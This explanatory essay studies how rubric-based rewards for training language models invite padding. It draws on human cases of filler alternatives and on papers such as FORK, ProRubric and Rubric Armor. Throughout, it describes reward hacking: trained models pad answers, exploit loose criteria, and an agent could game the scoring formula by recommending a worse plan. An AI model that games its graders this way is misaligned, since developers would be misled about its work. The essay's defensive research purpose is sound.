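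| 20,000 | Biden and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The generals said it could not accomplish the mission |

Obama replied that two of the four options were unrealistic and the other two were really the same, so he had one option. Sending 85,000 troops was infeasible, and sending 30,000–35,000 was close to a restatement of the 40,000 option. The 20,000 option may have been included only to be rejected. General David Petraeus cited a war game as evidence that it would fail, but Woodward calls this highly misleading because the game was mostly discussion. Woodward's account relies partly on the memories of people who were on opposite sides of the argument.

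Obama asked for another option and, when none came, helped to design one. He ordered 30,000 troops, with withdrawals to begin after 18 months. The number was close to Gates's, but Obama had pressed for a faster deployment and an earlier exit than the military's chart showed. Comparing the options by troop numbers alone would have missed the difference in timing, which mattered to him.

Readers who know the trick can correct for it, but doing so can make the problem worse. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) relays a former White House official's explanation that planners who need 50,000 troops will ask for 100,000 if they expect the White House to halve every request. A grader that discounted every list of alternatives by a fixed fraction could likewise encourage longer lists, but one that identified and rejected particular fillers would not.

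### Alternatives that a court can reject

American environmental law has required federal agencies to consider alternatives since 1970. Before an agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the consequences. The original law described the alternatives only as "alternatives to the proposed action". Since a 2023 amendment, the U.S. Code section *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations* has required a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. The agency must also analyse any harm to the environment from doing nothing.

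Federal rules had set a standard of quality long before Congress did. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternatives including the proposed action* (2016) required agencies to evaluate all reasonable alternatives objectively and briefly explain why they had eliminated any from detailed study. The White House withdrew these government-wide rules in 2025, and that same year the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices in such reviews. The older decisions below therefore show what judges could detect, but not how they would rule today.

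One court case concerned a land exchange between the US Forest Service and a timber company. The agency's environmental impact statement considered doing nothing and two other alternatives that were virtually identical to each other. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this range was inadequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Serv*. The law requires the do-nothing option as a baseline, so the agency had in effect considered only one plan for the exchange.

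Courts also found a longer list inadequate because its entries, though different from one another, left out one side of the range. In the late 1970s the Forest Service had to decide which of 62 million acres of roadless land to recommend for protection as wilderness. Its draft listed ten ways to divide the land. In *State of Cal. v. Bergland* (1980), the trial court found that all but one of the alternatives the agency examined were heavily skewed towards development, and that the agency had not explained why it left out alternatives skewed towards wilderness. The Ninth Circuit agreed on appeal that the range was inadequate.

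Courts sometimes accept near-identical alternatives. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Analysis of Narrow Range of Alternatives in EIS* (2012), a law firm's commentary, describes a later case about thinning an experimental forest in Oregon. The Forest Service again considered two virtually identical alternatives, but this time the court approved. It had first accepted the agency's narrow statement of the project's purpose, which few alternatives could serve. Whoever defines the problem can therefore decide which alternatives count. If the agent in the database example could define its task as "replicate the database to the new cluster", dual writing would become irrelevant and a list of two replication schedules might look complete.

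### Interviews for jobs already filled

In 2020 the bank Wells Fargo adopted a rule that at least half of the people interviewed for jobs paying $100,000 or more a year had to be women, nonwhite or otherwise disadvantaged, according to Banking Dive. The rule could not ensure that managers would consider these candidates.

According to ESG Dive, current and former employees told *The New York Times* in 2022 that the bank was interviewing nonwhite and female candidates for jobs it had already filled. An investor lawsuit described by HR Dive alleged that managers also interviewed unqualified candidates. An unqualified candidate resembles a filler option, but a strong candidate for a filled job is a serious alternative that the bank does not consider. A grader that checked the quality of the list would find nothing wrong with it. Such an interview also cannot change who gets the job, whereas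 a comparison that an agent writes after choosing can still help a manager.

The bank suspended the rule in June 2022 and later replaced it with one based on job level instead of pay. In a statement that June, the bank said that nobody should go through an interview "without a real chance of receiving an offer" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). This resembles the decision-quality standard that an alternative must be able to win.

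The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and took no enforcement action, as Dale (2024) reported. Investors who said the bank had misled them about its hiring settled for $85 million. Shareholders also sued the directors over hiring and lending, and that case settled for $110 million, $100 million of which will fund mortgage assistance, according to BFA (2026), a law firm on the shareholders' side. A judge approved both settlements in May 2026. The bank maintained that the claims had no merit. Because the cases settled, no trial established how many interviews were shams.

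Managers, generals and agencies had reasons to want a particular result, and they could lose money or credibility if they were caught. A model in training needs no such motive to pad, and it has no reputation to protect. It also gets far more practice than any official, because it may write thousands of graded memos in a single run. The human cases therefore help identify the forms padding can take, but they are poor evidence of how often a trained model would use them.

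### The options people overlook

Organisations should still ask for alternatives, because people can overlook good ones. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) describe five studies of people facing important personal decisions. In the first study, where the full set of promising options was not obvious, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they named.

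Suppose a person lists four of ten promising options, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The list has a 60% chance of missing the best one. Asking for more alternatives is worthwhile if the additions come from the six missing options, but counting the alternatives doesn't show whether they do.

The other four studies tested a way to find the missing options, and people created more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts. The retailer's staff might ask how they could return to the old database if the move went wrong, which leads fairly directly to dual writing. But the prompts may be incomplete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and that the omitted ones seemed almost as important to them as the ones they had listed. These studies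 tested only people, so they don't show whether language models overlook as much.

Having many ideas also does little if nobody compares them. In 1975 a committee at the University of Wisconsin held a two-day meeting on coping with falling enrolment and produced 39 proposals. As Alexander recounts, the committee had three months to report and dropped several proposals because it could not collect the data in time. The task force's three-volume report became an appendix that few decision makers would read. Only one of the committee's proposals, a new formula for funding campuses, became policy.

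### Rating alternatives in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have a written standard for considering alternatives and a rubric for applying it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required standards for analysis. The resulting directive, ICD 203, lists nine elements of good work, and the fourth is that a report "incorporates analysis of alternatives". In intelligence, these are usually rival explanations or forecasts rather than courses of action. The official rating scale explains each criterion in a paragraph, sets detailed conditions for most ratings from poor to excellent, and adds notes with examples.

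In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would apply this scale the same way. They recruited 15 people with research training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, trained them for two hours, and had each rate the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The researchers omitted one criterion that did not suit these problems. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when scores depend mostly on the rater and near 1 when they depend mostly on the report.

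| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement on total score | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

A single rater's reliability was only poor to fair on the separate criteria, including the one for alternatives. Real reports are harder to judge than the ones these raters rated, although professional assessors may be more consistent than people new to the scale.

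The raters felt that the scale gave marks for the presence of certain features instead of their quality, and several called this box-ticking. One said that it rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another objected that a report that explained a probability wrongly could score below one that did not explain it at all. Under a similar rule, an agent that tried to describe how dual writing might fail but got a detail wrong could score below one that only named dual writing.

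Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report, but caution that raters can agree on a score that does not reflect the quality of the reasoning. Averaging scores would probably help less if the raters were copies of one language model, because the copies would share most of their biases.

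## Experiments with rewards that charge for padding

Like the rating scale for intelligence reports, rubrics used in training tend to reward features just for being present. In 2026, several research groups trained models with rewards meant to correct this, mainly on medical and scientific answers. None of them tested lists of alternatives. A reward called FORK lowers the score for unnecessary sentences. Another, called ProRubric, gives credit for meeting a criterion only if the answer also meets the related ones.

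### FORK: scoring every sentence

Ryu and colleagues, who pointed out that rubric scores measure recall but not precision, designed FORK to measure both. It works in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader finds the units that meet it. Those units share one point of credit equally. A unit that helps to meet several criteria adds up its shares.
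3. The grader sets a credit threshold for the answer, and units at or above it count as necessary. Its instructions also tell it to remove any unit that repeats an earlier one.
4. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.

Precision, *P*, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall, *R*, is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The reward is their F-score:

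$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β gives recall more weight.

Suppose the database rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the plan keeps the shop closed for less than ten minutes, it loses no orders, and the memo compares it with a serious rival. A short version of memo A has one sentence on the closure, one on lost orders and two on dual writing, so their credits are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, all four count as necessary. If they are also correct, the reward is 1. Memo C adds a sentence on each of the five fillers. The added sentences meet no criterion, so precision falls to 4/9 and the reward to 0.62.

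The result can be very different if the third criterion is "considers at least three alternatives". Memo B's five filler sentences then meet that criterion and get 0.2 of a point each. If the grader sets the threshold at 0.25, all five count as unnecessary and the reward is 0.44. At a threshold of 0.2, all five count as necessary and memo B can get full marks. Under the grader's instructions, a low threshold suits questions that call for a list, so the second result is quite possible. FORK can reliably penalize filler only when the rubric does not reward it.

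Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with FORK and several other rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win rate, and length is in characters.

| Reward | Win rate | Recall | Precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 3.1% | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 |
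| Coverage plus two generic criteria | 4.3% | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 |
| Coverage with more weight on things to avoid | 8.5% | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 |
| F-score, with the grader asked directly about each sentence | 44.0% | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 68.0% | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 |

FORK lowered recall by about three points and more than doubled precision. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8, the same as under standard coverage, and the answers were still less than half as long. The standard reward led to some extreme padding. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on it signed off three times and started again each time, recommending the same antihistamines.

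### Why telling the grader to penalize padding failed

The most useful comparison for anyone writing a rubric added two generic criteria to the sum. One required every claim to be correct. The other required every part of the answer to be needed, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". Adding both raised the win rate from 3.1% to only 4.3% and shortened the answers by 8%.

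The fixed penalty explains part of this failure. The medical rubrics have roughly 30 criteria each, so if the new criterion has an average weight, failing it lowers the score only slightly, and the extra material may meet several other criteria. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer also can't distinguish degrees of padding. If all 16 answers to a question contain padding, they all fail the new criterion, and an answer with two needless sentences scores no better on it than one with twenty.

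The win rate was 44.0% when the grader instead judged whether each sentence was necessary and correct, and the reward combined the resulting precision with recall. The instruction was much the same, but each unnecessary sentence now lowered the score. Ryu and colleagues changed both the unit of judgment and the way of combining scores, so this comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

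A separate test shows that it matters how precision and recall are combined. When FORK's reward averaged the two instead of using the F-score, recall reached only 26.2, not far above the original model's 22.6, because high precision made up for poor coverage. An agent trained that way might learn to write a very short memo with no alternatives.

The evidence for including precision in the reward is stronger than the evidence for FORK's way of measuring it. For the win rates in the table, the judge was instructed to mark down padding, which favours any reward that also penalises padding. With different instructions, FORK had a win rate of 84.8% and the simpler sentence-by-sentence version had 84.6%. A reward based on the grader's overall preference between the new answer and the original model's also did well, with a win rate of 65.4% under the first set of instructions, but its recall was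 five points lower than FORK's.

Gains were smaller in science, where the standard reward had done less damage. FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%, and the generic criteria raised it to 42.5%. On ResearchQA, which measures breadth, FORK won far more comparisons than the standard reward but lowered recall from 64.4 to 58.9. That loss may matter to a developer who wants an agent to survey every possible option.

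### ProRubric: criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here *W<sub>k</sub>* is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a model sorted 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, possible causes, examinations and clear communication. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In practice, the grader reads a paragraph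 describing each group and gives one verdict for the whole group.

Grouping reduces the reward for merely naming an alternative. Suppose three equally weighted criteria require a memo to name dual writing, describe it fairly and explain why the recommendation is better. An agent describes it fairly half of the time and explains the choice 20% of the time. Under an ordinary sum, naming dual writing always earns a third of the criteria's combined weight. If the criteria form a group and the agent's successes are independent, naming it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.2, or a tenth, of that weight.

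The paper also applied its edit test to grouped criteria, and the results fit this reasoning. The middle column uses the original criteria word for word, with an instruction that every criterion in a group must hold.

| Edit | Ordinary sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
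| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test. However, deleting the most important advice still lowered the score very little under every version. If an answer was already failing the relevant group, deleting more of what the group required could not lower its score.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. They measured coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. They also measured appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

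| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training had lost, and it slightly improved coverage. However, the ProRubric model's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the ordinary sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model met both but still wrote 5,277 characters.

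Strict grouping is probably not essential, because a single overall score for the whole checklist did just as well, as did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within groups (36.3). None of these versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, appropriateness was 36.9 but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same question, every answer then received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

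Two other papers also question the usual sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally even when the grader correctly separates met from unmet criteria, because the gap between its scores for met and unmet varies by criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Their method assumes that meeting a criterion is a sign of higher quality, which may no longer hold for "considers at least three alternatives" once an agent has learned to pad.

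The simplest remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was to fine-tune the model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's 54.1, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But scores fell on other tasks, including by 12 points on graduate-level science questions for an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could try the same approach for lists of alternatives, using a few thousand memos whose options experts had checked.

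### Aggregation or missing precision?

Ryu and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to the lack of a precision objective. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up separate criteria, citing the length experiment, in which halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points.

That result is good evidence that length alone isn't to blame, but it doesn't test precision. A length cap lets the policy choose what to cut. An agent that had to halve its memo could drop the analysis of dual writing and keep the five one-line fillers, because they add more to its score per word. FORK would lower the score for those particular lines.

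The paper's results also suggest that, even with grouping, answers can gain reward by adding unneeded content. In a comparison of 35 medical answers, adding correct material that no criterion had asked for raised the ordinary reward by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. ProRubric therefore discourages empty names but can encourage correct, unneeded material even more than the ordinary reward does. The researchers accept that this is why its answers stay long.

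Other evidence supports the aggregation explanation. With both models limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, a judge that saw no rubric compared ProRubric's medical answers with those of the model trained on the ordinary sum. It preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. FORK also departs from the ordinary sum, because its F-score prevents high recall from making up for very low precision. The same reward may have both faults.

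The papers also seem to disagree about generic criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion that rewarded answers for addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the person. Under the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as ProRubric achieved. But the criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and it closely resembled the physicians' criteria used to measure success. It also shortened answers by only 9%, close to the 8% in Ryu and colleagues' experiment. A heavily weighted general criterion may improve an answer in other ways, but it did not stop the policy from writing far too much in either experiment.

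One experiment could separate the explanations by training the same model on the same questions with four rewards.

| | No precision score | Precision score for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria added separately** | Ordinary sum | FORK |
| **Criteria grouped** | ProRubric | Both methods |

Each of the four models would need the same grader, length limit and number of training steps, and the researchers would measure appropriateness and win rate for each. If FORK restored appropriateness to about 54 and grouping added nothing further, missing precision would be the main fault. If appropriateness rose only in the bottom row, aggregation would be the main fault. If the combination did clearly better than either method alone, developers would need both. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding the criterion about scope to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, which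 hints that developers would need both.

### Dropping criteria at random

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to make each criterion a less dependable source of reward. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria at each training step and scores all 16 answers on the rest. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge of the results.

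Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising. Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. In science, criteria that asked for a comparison improved the most. The share met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. This suggests that dropout might also help with criteria that ask for alternatives, but a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on comparisons with the same dropout rate.

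Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If "considers alternatives" and "discusses other options" each have a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, and either one can reward the same padding. The researchers also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved results in both subjects and at every model size. A different method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers, did worse than no change, with a medical score of 27.0.

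Dropout doesn't penalize padding. Filler still raises the score whenever the alternatives criterion is kept, and the paper's analysis shows that dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage. But dropout makes the reward for satisfying a single criterion noisier, which probably slows the policy in learning to exploit it. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

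### Finding the loopholes

Developers can also look for padding before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model rewrites the rubric to catch it. The new rubric must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

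The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the model wrote directly. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style.

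An attacker could submit memo B to exploit the criterion "considers at least three alternatives". The repaired criterion might then require each option to fit the ten-minute limit. But the judge has to recognise that memo B is bad, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

Other loopholes become apparent only after a policy starts exploiting them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues have a large model read 32 answers every five training steps and look for suspicious patterns that the reward seems to encourage. The large model can add one penalty at a time, and a smaller model then deducts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each penalty that applies. Penalties expire when no answer in a sample triggers them.

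The main reward in these experiments came from a model of human preferences instead of a rubric. Late in training, the penalties raised scores from 3.39 to 3.84 on a counselling benchmark and from 56.0 to 60.8 on a creative writing benchmark. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Filler options would be harder to spot than these repeated words because they change with the question. For example, filler options such as retyping records or compressing backups share no words with a bad option in a memo about pricing.

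Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference model on about 15,000 extra pairs of answers that showed the habits they had found. A policy trained on the retrained model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. So a developer who repairs an alternatives criterion will probably need to check it again during training.

### Agreement on what is necessary

Most of these policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 35 billion. Language models also judged nearly all the results, and they disagreed on some important ones. For example, two judges compared medical answers from ProRubric and the untrained model without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

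Some judges come close to human agreement. On HealthBench answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about how complex a response should be, it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. Those criteria may come closest to testing whether an answer includes too much.

Ryu and colleagues tested how well candidate graders agreed with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.703 with that verdict on factual correctness but only 0.534 on necessity, where no candidate exceeded 0.575. FORK partly avoids this weakness by working out necessity from the rubric. The researchers could delete the 40% of sentences that FORK rated least necessary with almost no loss of recall. However, recall covers only what is in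 the rubric, so this test can't detect the loss of something useful that the rubric left out.

Necessity may be even harder to judge in a list of alternatives. "Compressing the old backups would save storage" is true, so it would pass FORK's factual check, and a grader could exclude it only by judging it unnecessary.

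## Writing a criterion that scores relevance and seriousness

FORK's grader agreed only weakly with stronger judges about which sentences an answer needs. But a criterion for alternatives can use easier questions, such as whether the retailer could compress its backups instead of moving its database. The scheme below breaks "considers alternatives" into such questions. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, but nobody has trained an agent on the whole scheme. The numbers in the worked example are invented.

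The grader extracts the options from the memo, merges any that restate the same option, tests each remaining one and combines the results into a score. The developer then uses memos of known quality to check the scores.

### Extracting and merging the options

The grader copies out every course of action the memo offers as an alternative, wherever it appears. If each option carries a penalty, an agent may try to combine several into one entry. The entry "a gradual approach, for example dual writing, a day-long copy or manual entry" contains three options.

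A sentence that openly rules out an option, as American agencies had to do for the alternatives they eliminated, neither earns nor loses points.

Two entries are the same option if they don't differ on any of the decision maker's objectives. The grader should merge such entries before testing them, because otherwise every copy of a good option could receive full credit.

### Six tests

| Test | Question for the grader | How an agent could game it |
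|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Could the decision maker carry out the option within the limits of the task? | Leave out the fact that rules it out |
| Real difference | Would it replace the recommendation and change the result on at least one objective? | Vary a detail that affects nothing |
| Same objectives | Does the memo compare it with the recommendation on every objective? | Invent ratings, or choose objectives on which the recommendation wins |
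| Fair best case | Does the memo include the strongest honest argument for it? | Praise it in general terms but omit its main advantage |
| Winning condition | Does the memo give a realistic condition under which it would be the better choice? | Give a condition that cannot arise |
| Removal | Would the case for the recommendation be weaker without it? | Use a filler to make the recommendation look good |

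The rubric should include the facts that decide feasibility, such as the ten-minute limit. Yang and colleagues similarly require each criterion to contain the facts a grader needs to apply it. The developer should also set the objectives before the agent writes, for example closure time, lost orders, engineering work and ease of reversal.

Even with fixed objectives, a memo could say it has compared the options without comparing them. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a judge that gave a medical answer credit for asking the patient's location, when the answer had only noted that guidelines differ by region. They instead score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports that content, and count only the lowest of the three scores. Models trained with their full method did better on medical tests, but the method also changed the training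 questions and revised the rubric, so the gain may not come from this rule. A simple version for memos is to have the grader quote the passage that makes the comparison and give no credit if it cannot find one.

The grader needs an independent advocate to check whether the memo makes a fair best case for an option. The advocate is a second model that receives the facts and the option's name, but not the memo, and writes the best argument the facts support. For dual writing, it would mention that the change is easy to reverse and that the two databases can be compared before switching. The grader could then recognise the strawman version as unfair. An advocate rewarded for persuasion might invent a case for retyping the records, so it should cite a fact for each claim and state when an option breaks a limit. It should also be a different model from the policy, because the same model might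 share the policy's blind spots.

A winning condition for dual writing is that the shop's application can already write to two databases. The condition has to be something the manager could discover or change, like the conditions ForeSci requested for alternative venues. "Retyping would be best if there were only 200 records" is true but useless, because the retailer has 12 terabytes of records.

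In the removal test, a grader compares the memo with and without the passage about an option, and isn't told which version is the original. A filler option can pass by serving as a contrast, as in "unlike retyping the records, our plan keeps the shop open". The grader should ask whether the shorter memo leaves a sceptical manager with a reasonable objection that the longer one answered. Without the passage on dual writing, the manager could ask why the retailer isn't using a method that is easier to reverse. Removing the line about retyping raises no such question. The grader doesn't need to read the agent's private reasoning, because the test only examines the argument in the memo.

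Some graders would miss the removal of the content a criterion requires. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a training judge had marked correct and deleted everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. As a control, they deleted general statements and left the required content.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting required content | Credit kept after deleting general statements |
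|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both judges usually gave credit for content that was no longer there. A developer should run the same check on a grader before relying on it for the removal test.

### Scoring the three memos again

Let an option's seriousness be the chance that a competent person with the same information would choose it. Suppose the chance is 0.30 for dual writing, 0.01 for each of the five fillers, and 0.65 for the recommendation. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, suppose also that each memo describes its options fairly and that the grader does not reject infeasible options outright.

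| Memo | Summed seriousness | Charge at 0.02 per option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dual writing only) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| B (five fillers) | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| C (dual writing and five fillers) | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Summing the seriousness already puts memo B far behind, but padding still pays slightly, because C's fillers add 0.05 to its score. The charge reverses this and puts A first. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the seriousness of option *i*, *c* is the charge and the memo lists *n* options, the score is

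$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - c)$$

Adding an option changes the score by *s* − *c*, so it raises the score only if the option's seriousness, *s*, exceeds the penalty, *c*. These memos would rank in the same order with any penalty between 0.01 and 0.30.

Statisticians use the same rule when a program may give several possible labels for a picture. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that balance the chance of missing the true label against the length of the list. If the program minimises that chance plus a fixed penalty for each label, the best list contains every label whose probability is at least the penalty. The paper also points out that there is generally no reason to give exactly five labels every time. Likewise, a decision with one serious rival needs only one alternative.

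The penalty also makes searching for a serious option worth more than adding filler. In the earlier example, a 1,000-token search had a 60% chance of producing a serious option. If that option is as serious as dual writing, the search now adds 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17, to the score on average, while a filler option subtracts 0.01. However, a memo with no alternatives scores 0, which is higher than B's score, so a policy that rarely finds serious options could learn to list none. To prevent this, a developer might first fine-tune the policy on good examples.

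The deduction for each option must exceed the average seriousness score that the grader gives fillers, including its mistakes. If the grader gives a filler 0.10 instead of 0.01 in 15% of cases, the average is 0.0235 and padding raises the total score again. Training would also favour whichever fillers the grader overrates most. Raising the deduction to 0.05 would make padding lower the total score, but it would also discourage listing an unusual option with a 4% chance of being chosen.

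An agent could exploit the formula by recommending dual writing, which is probably the worse plan, and listing "replicate and switch" as the alternative. This would raise its score from 0.28 to 0.63. The developer can prevent this by adding the recommendation's own seriousness to the score, so that the total is the same whichever of the two plans the memo recommends. Other criteria can then reward the better choice.

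A grader could estimate seriousness directly. Alternatively, the developer could give several models the facts and a neutral description of each option, shuffle the options, and count how often the models choose each one. Neither method is sure to match what competent people would choose, so experts should check a sample.

### Wording the criterion: lessons from MoReBench

Good reasoning can also lose points because of how a rubric's criteria are worded. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, using 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, each weighted from −3 to +3. The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, that each test one thing, and that don't overlap.

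In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue valuable research or turn back because a climber called Alex shows signs of altitude sickness. One criterion gives two points for stating that the implications of each option "must be considered", which a response can do without considering them. Another gives two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, which a sound argument might never mention. None of the 20 criteria gives credit for proposing a third option.

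Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that such wording made models look worse than they were. They had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 public criteria against the benchmark's rule that most good responses should meet each one. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. One original criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires it to discuss the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future care. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, almost entirely because of the rewritten criteria.

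Looser criteria raise scores whether or not the reasoning was sound, so this increase is weak evidence on its own. A fairer comparison uses 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a person and one by a model, that make the same or nearly the same point. The same responses met the human-written criteria 81.4% of the time and the model-written ones 89.4%. The human-written criteria often included an extra requirement. For example, one response to a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college failed the human-written criterion, which required it to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane. It passed the model-written one, which required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog.

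The rewriting probably loosened the criteria too much for training. Five models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, each met at least 94% of the rewritten criteria, which would leave GRPO little to learn from. Loose wording also allows the empty credit that Fan and Yoon found. They note that a response can earn credit under "considers the patient's location" that it would not earn under "asks for the patient's location."

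It also matters whether a rubric credits alternatives at all. In a dilemma about whether to release cooling aerosols into the atmosphere, a model-written rubric gave credit for going beyond the two choices, for instance by releasing the aerosols over only one region. According to GPT-5.4, the human-written rubric had no equivalent criterion, so a response that found this option would have earned nothing for it.

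A criterion for alternatives can avoid both extremes by leaving open which option the memo discusses but stating exactly what it must show.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Considers at least three alternatives" | Too loose: five fillers meet it |
| "Explains that dual writing could let the two copies drift apart" | Too narrow: a memo could examine another good rival, or a different weakness |
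| "Compares the recommendation with its strongest feasible rival on closure time, lost orders and ease of reversal" | Suits any good rival, but the grader must know which rivals are feasible |

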